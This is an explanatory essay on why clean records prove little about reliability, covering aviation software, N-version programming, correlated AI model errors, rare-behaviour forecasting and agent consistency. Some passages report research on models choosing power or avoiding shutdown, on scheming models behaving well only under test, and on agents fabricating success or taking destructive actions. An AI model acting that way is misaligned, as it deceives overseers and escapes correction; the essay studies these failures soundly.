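NATS's flight-planning system had processed more than 15 million plans before one of them stopped it in August 2023. A system that failed every 20 months on average might have produced the same record, so the record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. The calculation behind this figure limits what any clean record can prove.

### The rule of three

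Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of its uses, and one use has no effect on the next. It gets through a single use with probability 1 − *p*, so it gets through *n* uses with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A long clean run would be unlikely if *p* were large. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would have produced the clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out is therefore the one for which

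**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

***p* ≈ 3/*n***

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* uses without a failure is about 3 divided by *n*. For NATS, 15 million flight plans processed without a failure gave an upper bound of 1 failure in 5 million. The system handled roughly 3 million plans a year, so an average of one failure every 20 months was still possible.

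The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. The rule gives only the highest failure rate at which a run with no failures would not be surprising. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n* and a second raises it to 6.3/*n*, so a tester who sees one failure needs almost 60% more uses to support the original claim.

The same arithmetic supports the FAA's refusal to exempt the largest jet engines from its new bird test. General Electric's ten years without a loss of power from birds covered fewer than 20 million flights, too few to rule out such a loss about once in 7 million flights.

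### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want any failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this target is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one.

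By the rule of three, showing from experience that the target is met would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 100 years to reach that total.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one in ten billion per hour. Testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems, and with ten the average wait would be 114,000 years.

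Engineers can estimate very low failure rates for physical systems by measuring how quickly each part wears out and calculating how the failures combine. This method doesn't work for software, which doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start and cause a failure only when a particular input triggers them. Engineers also can't rely on the safety margins they use for physical structures. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on an almost identical one.

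Regulators dealt with the difficulty by leaving software faults out of the billion-hour figure. The industry's software standard stated that no available method could estimate the chance of remaining errors with enough confidence, and it relied on good practice and documentation instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes similar wording about methods that predict reliability from the way a program was developed. Littlewood and Strigini thought the exclusion was inconsistent, because a target derived from an analysis of how much risk passengers should bear ought to cover every cause of a crash, including software faults.

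Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and the rest take longer to find. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the program could run for an average of 289 time units between failures after 6,380 units of testing. After 74,364 units, the average was 1,054, so nearly 12 times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

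As testers removed the first few bugs from a small program, its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend. If it continued, the program would reach the required reliability once testers had removed 23 bugs. At ten inputs a second, finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

A developer can also point to its past successes. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n* and nothing else is known about it, then by a standard Bayesian argument the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successful projects this is 90%, which leaves a 10% chance that the ninth will miss its target. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that combining such a record with a long failure-free test helps only a little. If a regulator wants a system to run for a million hours and the developer tests it for a thousand, nearly all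 the confidence has to come from what people believed before the test.

Extremely reliable software may still be possible. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using a great many of them for years, and someone deciding whether to turn on a new system has no such record.

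### Miles without a death

Driverless cars have an easier target than airliners, because human drivers have fatal crashes fairly often. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) applied the same rule to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company's cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than human drivers. That would take a test fleet of 100 cars 12 and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

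The 275 million mile figure applies only if nobody dies, which is unlikely if the cars are only about as safe as human drivers. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so by the same rule a company could show that its cars match the human injury rate by driving about 4 million miles without an injury. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the cars match the human death rate, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still fail badly in the rare ones that kill.

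Commercial driverless fleets now cover the distance much faster than 100 test cars could, though they do not cover it with the same software.

### What an update does to the evidence

The rule of three applies to *n* uses of one system under one set of conditions. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks. After five years it has driven 260 million miles, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. But each version has driven only 6 million miles. Even without a death, that is too few to rule out a rate of one death every 2 million miles, about 46 times the human rate.

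Starting again from zero after every update is too strict if the change is small and engineers can show that it affects nothing else, for example that a new dashboard font does not affect the brakes. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping safety-critical functions separate and simple so that engineers can show this. Showing this is harder for a neural network, because retraining it to correct one kind of mistake can change its behaviour on other inputs.

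Repairing a program makes its past record weaker evidence of its reliability. Most models of software reliability assume that a fix works, but a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a repaired program has to run for a long time without a failure caused by the repair before anyone can be sure it is even as reliable as it was before. In some large, old systems, reliability stops improving because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

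A change in users has a similar effect. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and troublesome at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use a failure rate measured in one setting to predict the rate in another. AI models often gain new kinds of users and get new versions in the same month.

### How backups are supposed to work

If designers can't show that any single program is reliable enough, they can try to avoid depending on one. British nuclear guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further safety had to come from separate equipment. By the rule of three, 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would support that failure rate, which is a feasible test.

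Adding a backup is attractive because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If two channels each fail independently once in 10,000 demands, both fail together once in 100 million. Testers can check each channel in a reasonable time and then calculate a joint failure rate that is too low to measure by testing.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other. Reliability engineers call this share β, and the chance that both channels fail is approximately

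**β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²**

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and β at 5%, the first term is 5 in a million and the second is about 9 in a billion. The pair fails about once in 200,000 demands, 500 times as often as simple multiplication would predict. Almost all the risk comes from the shared causes. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would barely change the result, although simple multiplication would predict one failure in a trillion demands. To bring the pair's failure rate within a factor of two of the one in 100 million predicted by multiplication, engineers would have to cut shared failures from 5% of each channel's failures to 0.01%.

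It can be fair to assume that hardware failures are independent if the channels are physically separate, as NATS's two systems were. But both systems ran the same program, so β was 100% for a fault in the code.

Testers can't easily measure β when it is small. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, a system of three programs that takes a majority vote would fail about once in 3 billion hours. But suppose two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers might then report a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Experiments can therefore show that programs do not fail independently, but they cannot establish independence at the failure rates that matter most.

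### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

One answer to NATS's problem is to have different people write the backup. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs from the same specification, and the system uses the result most of the programs agree on. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used a pair for signals around Gothenburg.

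In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Leveson is the engineer who later developed STPA. The experiment had four main steps:

1. Twenty-seven students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. It had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another.
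2. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Every student got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program.
3. The researchers ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.
4. They counted the inputs on which two or more programs failed.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

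Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, covered only one of the two ways this can happen. The students came from two universities, but a preliminary analysis found that every shared fault involved programs from both.

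Programs written by people who never communicate can still fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and every program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and no chance of failing on the others. Each program then fails once in 10,000 inputs. Two programs fail together on 1% of the hard inputs, which is once in 100,000 inputs. Multiplying their separate failure rates would give once in 100 million, which is too low by a factor of 1,000.

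Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes objections from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California at Los Angeles and his former students. They said the programmers were students working casually, 200 tests were far too few for life-critical software, and the study lacked the strict rules for isolating teams that the method required. In their own experiment with six programs, the critics had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

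Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' studies that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that faults don't have to be identical to cause failures on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. The critics later reported that testing after acceptance had uncovered five more faults, two of which were identical. That is a tiny sample, but it fits Knight and Leveson's suggestion that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The strongest reply was a NASA study that also rejected independence, using 20 programs written with a method close to the critics' own.

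A stronger objection is that Knight and Leveson counted a system failure whenever a majority of programs failed, even if the programs gave different wrong answers. The critics said a system produces a wrong result only when the wrong answers agree. Whether this matters depends on what the system can do when its programs disagree. The A310's slat and flap control could disconnect and leave the aircraft able to fly and land safely, and the Swedish signals turned red. Detecting a disagreement helps much less when a system has to keep acting.

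The paper also acknowledges that the experiment covered one problem, that the longest program had only 1,004 lines, and that most of the students had little professional experience. Combining versions still reduced failures. The average program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, while groups of three failed on about 4 in 100,000, roughly 17 times less often. If all the programs had failed independently at the average rate, groups of three would have failed on about 1.5 in a million. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, also finds clear evidence that diversity brings some gain over a single version.

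### The same mistakes from different AI models

AI coding agents have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with them in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using the same anti-missile specification. Agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs, 23 in each of three programming languages. Twenty-one of these failed the acceptance test, and the agents did not get a chance to repair them. Shape of Code compares the joint failures in the two experiments, each on a million inputs:

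| | Expected if independent | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Students, Pascal (1986)** | 127 | 1,255 | About 10 |
| **AI agents, Pascal (2026)** | 6 | 426 | About 70 |
| **AI agents, Python (2026)** | 57 | 424 | About 7 |
| **AI agents, Rust (2026)** | 6 | 424 | About 70 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' did, and Ron and colleagues still found that voting improved reliability on average. But in two of the three languages, joint failures exceeded the number expected if failures were independent by a much wider margin than in 1986. The observed totals are almost the same in every language, which suggests that the joint failures came from the problem itself or from tendencies the models share, and that changing the language did little to make failures independent. The specification has been public for 40 years, so it may also have been in some models' training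 data.

Language models tend to share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In a set of 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second set, of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

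Random choice is a weak baseline for judging whether models share errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People would probably also agree more often than chance predicts. If an answer key contains mistakes, two good models will seem to share an error when both are right, which may explain part of the agreement among accurate models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. For each pair of models, it estimates from all the other models how often wrong answers to the same question coincide, so an especially tempting option does not count as evidence that the two are alike.

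Kim and colleagues' percentages also can't be used directly as β in the formula for backups. They measure how often two models give the same answer when both have failed, while β measures how often one model's failure comes with the other's. Both matter. When two models fail together, a system that compares their answers can still notice a disagreement and ask a person, but it gets no warning if they agree.

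This is a problem for developers who use one AI model to check another. Kim and colleagues had the best models grade the rest and found that each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was sometimes especially large for models from the grader's own company.

A recent test on Colombian law shows that a majority vote among models may add little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The weaker models must have lowered the vote's accuracy, but their weakness alone is unlikely to explain the result. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and erred independently,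 the majority would be right on about 98% of the questions. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which model is right.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The rule of three uses only whether the system failed each test. Language models provide more information because they generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. A developer who measures the chance of a harmful answer to each question learns which questions nearly caused a failure, even if the test produced no harmful answers.

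Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these chances to predict what would happen with many more questions. They work at Anthropic and other institutions, and their method comes from extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. It has four steps:

1. Put *m* test questions to the model and estimate, for each one, the probability *p* that the answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
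2. Convert each probability to a score, **ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)**, which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find *S*(ψ), the share of questions that score higher, and fit a straight line, **ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b***.
4. Extend the line to the point where *S* is 1/*n*. This gives the score to expect from the riskiest of *n* questions, **ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a***, which converts back to a probability.

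High scores are rare, so the line slopes downwards and *a* is negative. Suppose, as an invented example, that the developer tests 1,000 questions, of which 1 in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. On a straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of questions raises ψ by the same amount, which here means multiplying −ln *p* by two-thirds. Extending the line then gives an estimated chance of about 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 questions and about 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

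The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write many requests, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared the forecasts with the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, *p* was the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without generating thousands of answers.

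The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores did worse and underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. But the new method's average error across the main tests was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts outside the tenfold range must have been very far off.

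Those tests concern misuse. A second set is closer to accidents, because nobody was trying to cause harm. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job such as sales or medical advice. They asked the model to choose between two actions, one of which would, for example, gain it more power or keep it from being shut down. They used samples in which no prompt had made the model favour the bad action to forecast how often a prompt would. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. However, the model was only choosing between written options, which is very different from acting in the world.

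The forecasts assume that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the ten points used to fit it are representative. Jones and colleagues checked the first assumption only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, while popular models receive billions of questions. The second may fail because an unlucky sample can tilt a line fitted to so few points.

The other assumption is that questions in use come from the same distribution as the test questions. The researchers ensured this by drawing both from one pool, and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. In practice, users find new purposes for a model, and attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test questions from past use and updating the forecast as new questions arrive, which would help with gradual changes.

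The method also depends on measuring near misses. NATS's software gave the same response every time it received the same plan, so each plan had a failure probability of either zero or one. For this fault, the probability was zero for every plan before the one for Paris, and extrapolating from those zeros would not have revealed a problem with a waypoint in North Dakota.

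## What experiments show when AI models meet unfamiliar inputs

Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare harmful answers depend on users asking the same sorts of questions as the testers. When users ask something else, the model faces distribution shift. Researchers can study this directly by giving a model scenes, wordings or tool responses unlike those in its training data and counting how often it fails.

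### Why a model can be wrong without showing doubt

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over many examples. If one kind of input makes up 1 in 10,000 examples, a model that gets every such input wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, so training does little to correct the mistake. If the data contain no such input, the model's output for it depends on whatever pattern happened to fit the other examples.

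A model's output for an unfamiliar input can look confident. Suppose a car's software reduces each object on the road to a number *x* and calculates the probability that the object is solid as 1/(1 + e^(−2*x*)). In the training data, soft objects such as plastic bags have values between −2 and 0, and solid ones such as rocks have values between 0 and 2. At *x* = 2, the formula gives 98%. The car then encounters a crumpled foil blanket, which is unlike anything in the training data. Its shine pushes *x* up to 10, and the formula gives more than 99.9999%. The formula only measures how far an object lies from the boundary between the two known kinds, so the blanket gets a more confident answer than any object in the training data. Neural networks use far more numbers, but many networks turn their final scores into probabilities in a similar way.

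Well before 2025, researchers found image classifiers that did well on standard photographs but worse on blurred ones or on familiar objects at odd angles.

### Rare scenes in a driving simulator

Fail2Drive is a simulator test that puts driving software into rare situations, such as animals crossing or a completely blocked road. *BLUE* (2026), a paper about a new driving model, gives the success rates of several systems on ordinary scenes and on rare ones:

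| Driving system | Success on ordinary scenes | Success on rare scenes |
|---|---|---|
| **AlignDrive** | 75.7% | 62.7% |
| **BevAD** | 83.3% | 68.7% |
| **TFv6** | 93.3% | 70.7% |

TFv6 failed on 6.7% of the ordinary scenes and 29.3% of the rare ones, more than four times as often. It was ten percentage points ahead of BevAD on ordinary scenes but only two points ahead on rare ones, so the ordinary score alone would overstate its advantage. The paper's new model succeeded on 59% of the rare scenes, compared with 55% for SimLingo, the system it builds on.

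### Reworded requests and faulty tools

AI agents can meet unfamiliar inputs in users' requests and in the responses from their software tools. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) altered both in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second was τ-bench, in which an agent handles simulated customer-service requests such as refunds and changes to bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the team used only the other 26.

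They made three kinds of change:

- **Wording.** They wrote five paraphrases of each request that kept its meaning, in the way that "end my plan" means the same as "cancel my subscription".
- **Tool faults.** They made tools time out or return errors with a fixed probability of 20%.
- **Formats.** They renamed parts of the tools' interfaces and changed how dates and other data appeared.

An agent's score for each kind of change is its accuracy after the change divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80% of the original tasks and 60% of the reworded ones would score 0.75.

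Most models scored close to the maximum on tool faults and new formats, but their sensitivity to rewording varied a lot. Rabanser and colleagues found this surprising, since a broken tool seems a bigger problem than a paraphrase. This may be because an error message makes the problem obvious, as Bainbridge wanted failures to be, while nothing marks a rewording as unusual. The changes were also fairly mild. A tool that returned a plausible but false answer, like the angle-of-attack sensor on Flight 302, would be a harder test than one that timed out.

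### Repeating the same task

An agent may also fail on an input it has already handled correctly. If it succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

This figure assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. Another agent that always solved 90% of the tasks and always failed the rest would have the same average success rate, but it would get eight out of eight on the tasks it could solve. Its users could learn which tasks not to give it, whereas users of the first agent could not predict when it would fail.

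Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran each task five times. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is

**(2*p* − 1)²**

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, as does one that fails all five. An agent that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04.

Consistency was low for every model, including the newest. From run to run, the agents tended to choose the same types of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to attempt a task. The researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in text generation for models that allowed it, so the remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding and server load. Over the 24 months of releases, an overall score that combined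 consistency, robustness to changes and predictability of failure rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

The same multiplication can underestimate how often agents complete long tasks without an error, because it assumes that errors are independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that they are not, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. If errors were independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. If 1% of steps still went wrong but the errors came in bursts of ten, there would be a tenth as many bursts as there were single errors, and about 90% of runs would have none. The runs that did go wrong would contain many more errors.

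In Vending-Bench, AI agents run a simulated vending-machine business. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's working memory was. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which examined more than 3,100 runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, found that bad planning and forgetting accounted for a larger share of failures as tasks got longer. The two results are compatible because a model can lose track of an early instruction long before its memory is full.

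### Measuring whether errors are consistent

An agent that makes a different mistake each time may need a different remedy from one that always makes the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied which kind of error dominates as models improve and tasks get longer. The research came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. It uses a standard formula from statistics:

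**error = bias² + variance**

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how far separate runs scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if every run goes wrong in the same way and approaches 1 if nearly all the error comes from variance.

Suppose an agent attempts a coding task twice and four tests check its work. A passed test counts as 1 and a failed test as 0. Each run fails one test:

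| | Run 1 fails | Run 2 fails | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same mistake** | Test 4 | Test 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| **Different mistakes** | Test 3 | Test 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

In the second row, tests 3 and 4 each have an average result of 0.5, which is 0.5 below the correct value. Squaring this gives 0.25 for each of the two tests, and averaging over all four tests gives a bias² of 0.125. The individual results are also 0.5 away from their average, so the variance is also 0.125.

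For a single test of this kind, the ratio equals the pass rate. If an agent passes a test in 90% of runs, the error is 0.1, bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, so the incoherence is 0.9. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs of the same task will therefore look almost perfectly incoherent, whatever caused it.

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, whose sizes run up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers generally took at least 30 samples per question or task. They used four kinds of task:

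- **Multiple-choice questions** on science and general knowledge. The leading models gave a probability for each option, so that they could express uncertainty, and the researchers used a version of the formula suited to probabilities.
- **Coding tasks** from a benchmark called SWE-bench, with unit tests to check the results.
- **Questions about AI safety**, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.
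- **An artificial task** in which small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

### The effects of task length and model size

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers took runs on the same question and split them at the median length. The longer runs were much more incoherent but about as accurate.

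Instructing a model to reason for longer improved its accuracy but reduced incoherence only slightly, and not at all for Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers worked better. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. But averaging doesn't correct a mistake that all the answers share, and it can't help after an agent has already taken an action such as deleting a file.

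The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. In the artificial task, bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. The paper also reports an earlier survey of 15 people, in which the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent with another group.

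Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. In the accompanying blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry" and causes a meltdown. They do not think this makes AI safe. They still worry about developers specifying goals badly and then training them into the system, and they want more research on that problem.

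### The dispute over industrial accidents

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the paper could have honestly reported a result about task length but rejects its inference about future AI. RobertM argues that the paper defines "incoherence" in a narrow technical sense and then relies on the ordinary sense. For example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely incoherent by the paper's measure, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it would not pursue harmful goals. The post also argues that larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones in most experiments, and that the small networks in the artificial task failed for lack of ability, which is not evidence of what a capable system would try to do.

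Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, apologised for parts of the blog post, which he called sloppy. The team revised it to clarify that the measure describes the make-up of errors, not their number. He defended the paper itself, arguing that the model in RobertM's example would be much less worrying than one with consistent errors, because any wrong goal it pursued would change from run to run. He said that an AI scheming against its developers would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. On model size, he pointed out that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings.

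Neither the survey nor the artificial task is strong evidence about large models. The point about scheming is reasonable for a model that schemes during the test, but a model that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere would produce no errors for the test to measure.

The comparison with industrial accidents is also doubtful because many such accidents happen every time the same conditions occur. NATS's flight-planning system stopped every time it received the plan for Paris. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor kept giving it the same false reading. *The Hot Mess of AI* associates failures without variance with wrong goals, and by its measure the NATS failure has no variance. But a harmful act that a model chose deliberately in one run out of 1,000 would count as variance. The measure shows whether a failure repeats, which helps in deciding whether to try again or redesign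 the system, but it does not show whether the failure was an accident.

Even the result about task length has more than one explanation. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. The extra scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models. This would weaken claims about how models work, but the correlation could still help predict failures.

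A third post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure groups together failures that need different remedies. An agent may forget a warning, fail to look for information that was easy to find, or understand the danger and act badly anyway. To test for forgetting, the post suggests repeating the warning just before the decision. If the agent then acts safely, it had probably forgotten. The author expects forgetting to explain most incoherent failures on long tasks but has not run the experiment.

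The main models in *The Hot Mess of AI* date from the first half of 2025. Rabanser and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their results also suggest that greater capability does not reliably make a model more consistent. These results are a partial check on *The Hot Mess of AI* because they measure how much outcomes vary, rather than what share of the error comes from variance.

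### Whether a model knows when to stop or ask

Inconsistent agents would be less dangerous if they could identify when they were likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task, then checked the ratings in two ways.

Calibration measures how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. But an agent that succeeds 80% of the time can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 80% for every task, which would not help anyone choose which results to check. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination. For every possible pair of one success and one failure, they checked whether the agent had been more confident about the success. An agent that assigned its confidence at random would be more confident about the success in about 50%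 of pairs.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. A company could therefore have an agent whose confidence is accurate on average but doesn't reliably show which tasks need a person's attention.

Errors in the benchmark can distort these results. If an agent solves a task but the answer key is wrong, the agent looks overconfident. Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks improved predictability for almost every agent, mostly because of better calibration.

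The ratings also came after the work was done, so they do not test whether an agent can recognise a problem before it acts. A rating at that stage can still be used to check a draft, but it cannot prevent an irreversible action. The ratings measure whether an agent can predict failure, which is not quite the same as recognising an unfamiliar input, because a model may fail on a familiar sum or cope well with a strange request.

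How much this matters depends on whether a person reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers could check the output before using it.

### Real frequencies and real consequences

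Experimenters choose how often unusual inputs occur, so their results don't give a failure rate for normal use. For example, the driving model TFv6 failed on about 29% of Fail2Drive's simulated rare scenes. At that rate, a car that met such a scene every 1,000 miles would fail in one about every 3,400 miles, while a car that met one every 100,000 miles would fail about every 340,000 miles.

Other driving tests have the same limitation. For *SteerVLA* (2026), researchers chose 11 kinds of scene that they believed to be rare, such as an emergency vehicle needing to pass. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a more systematic method. Software counted how often each element of a scene appeared in the written descriptions that accompany driving datasets and ranked the scenes by rarity. People then checked the results and selected 1,000 scenes. But this method measures what is rare in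 the datasets, whose makers may have collected unusual scenes on purpose or missed common ones. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail 20% of the time as an experimental setting, not as an estimate of how often real tools fail.

The consequences of failures are even harder to reproduce in experiments. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge whether agents had broken rules, for example by changing a booking without permission, and weighted each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common problem was a wrong charge or refund. But the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, while in practice exposing a customer database could cost thousands of times as much as a small billing error. The researchers kept safety out of their overall score so that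 a good average would not hide a rare disaster.

Tests that check only whether an agent finished its task can miss harm it caused along the way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also checked what agents did during long tasks. Some runs that the benchmark had scored as solved included irreversible, destructive actions, and some agents had fabricated their success.

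## What road records show about driverless cars

Driverless taxis provide a count of failures over real miles, which laboratory experiments cannot. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, because other operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's public data hub.

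### Crashes per mile

The newest independent comparison with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. It compares them with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places and years. The paper is a preprint that had not passed peer review when it came out in July 2026.

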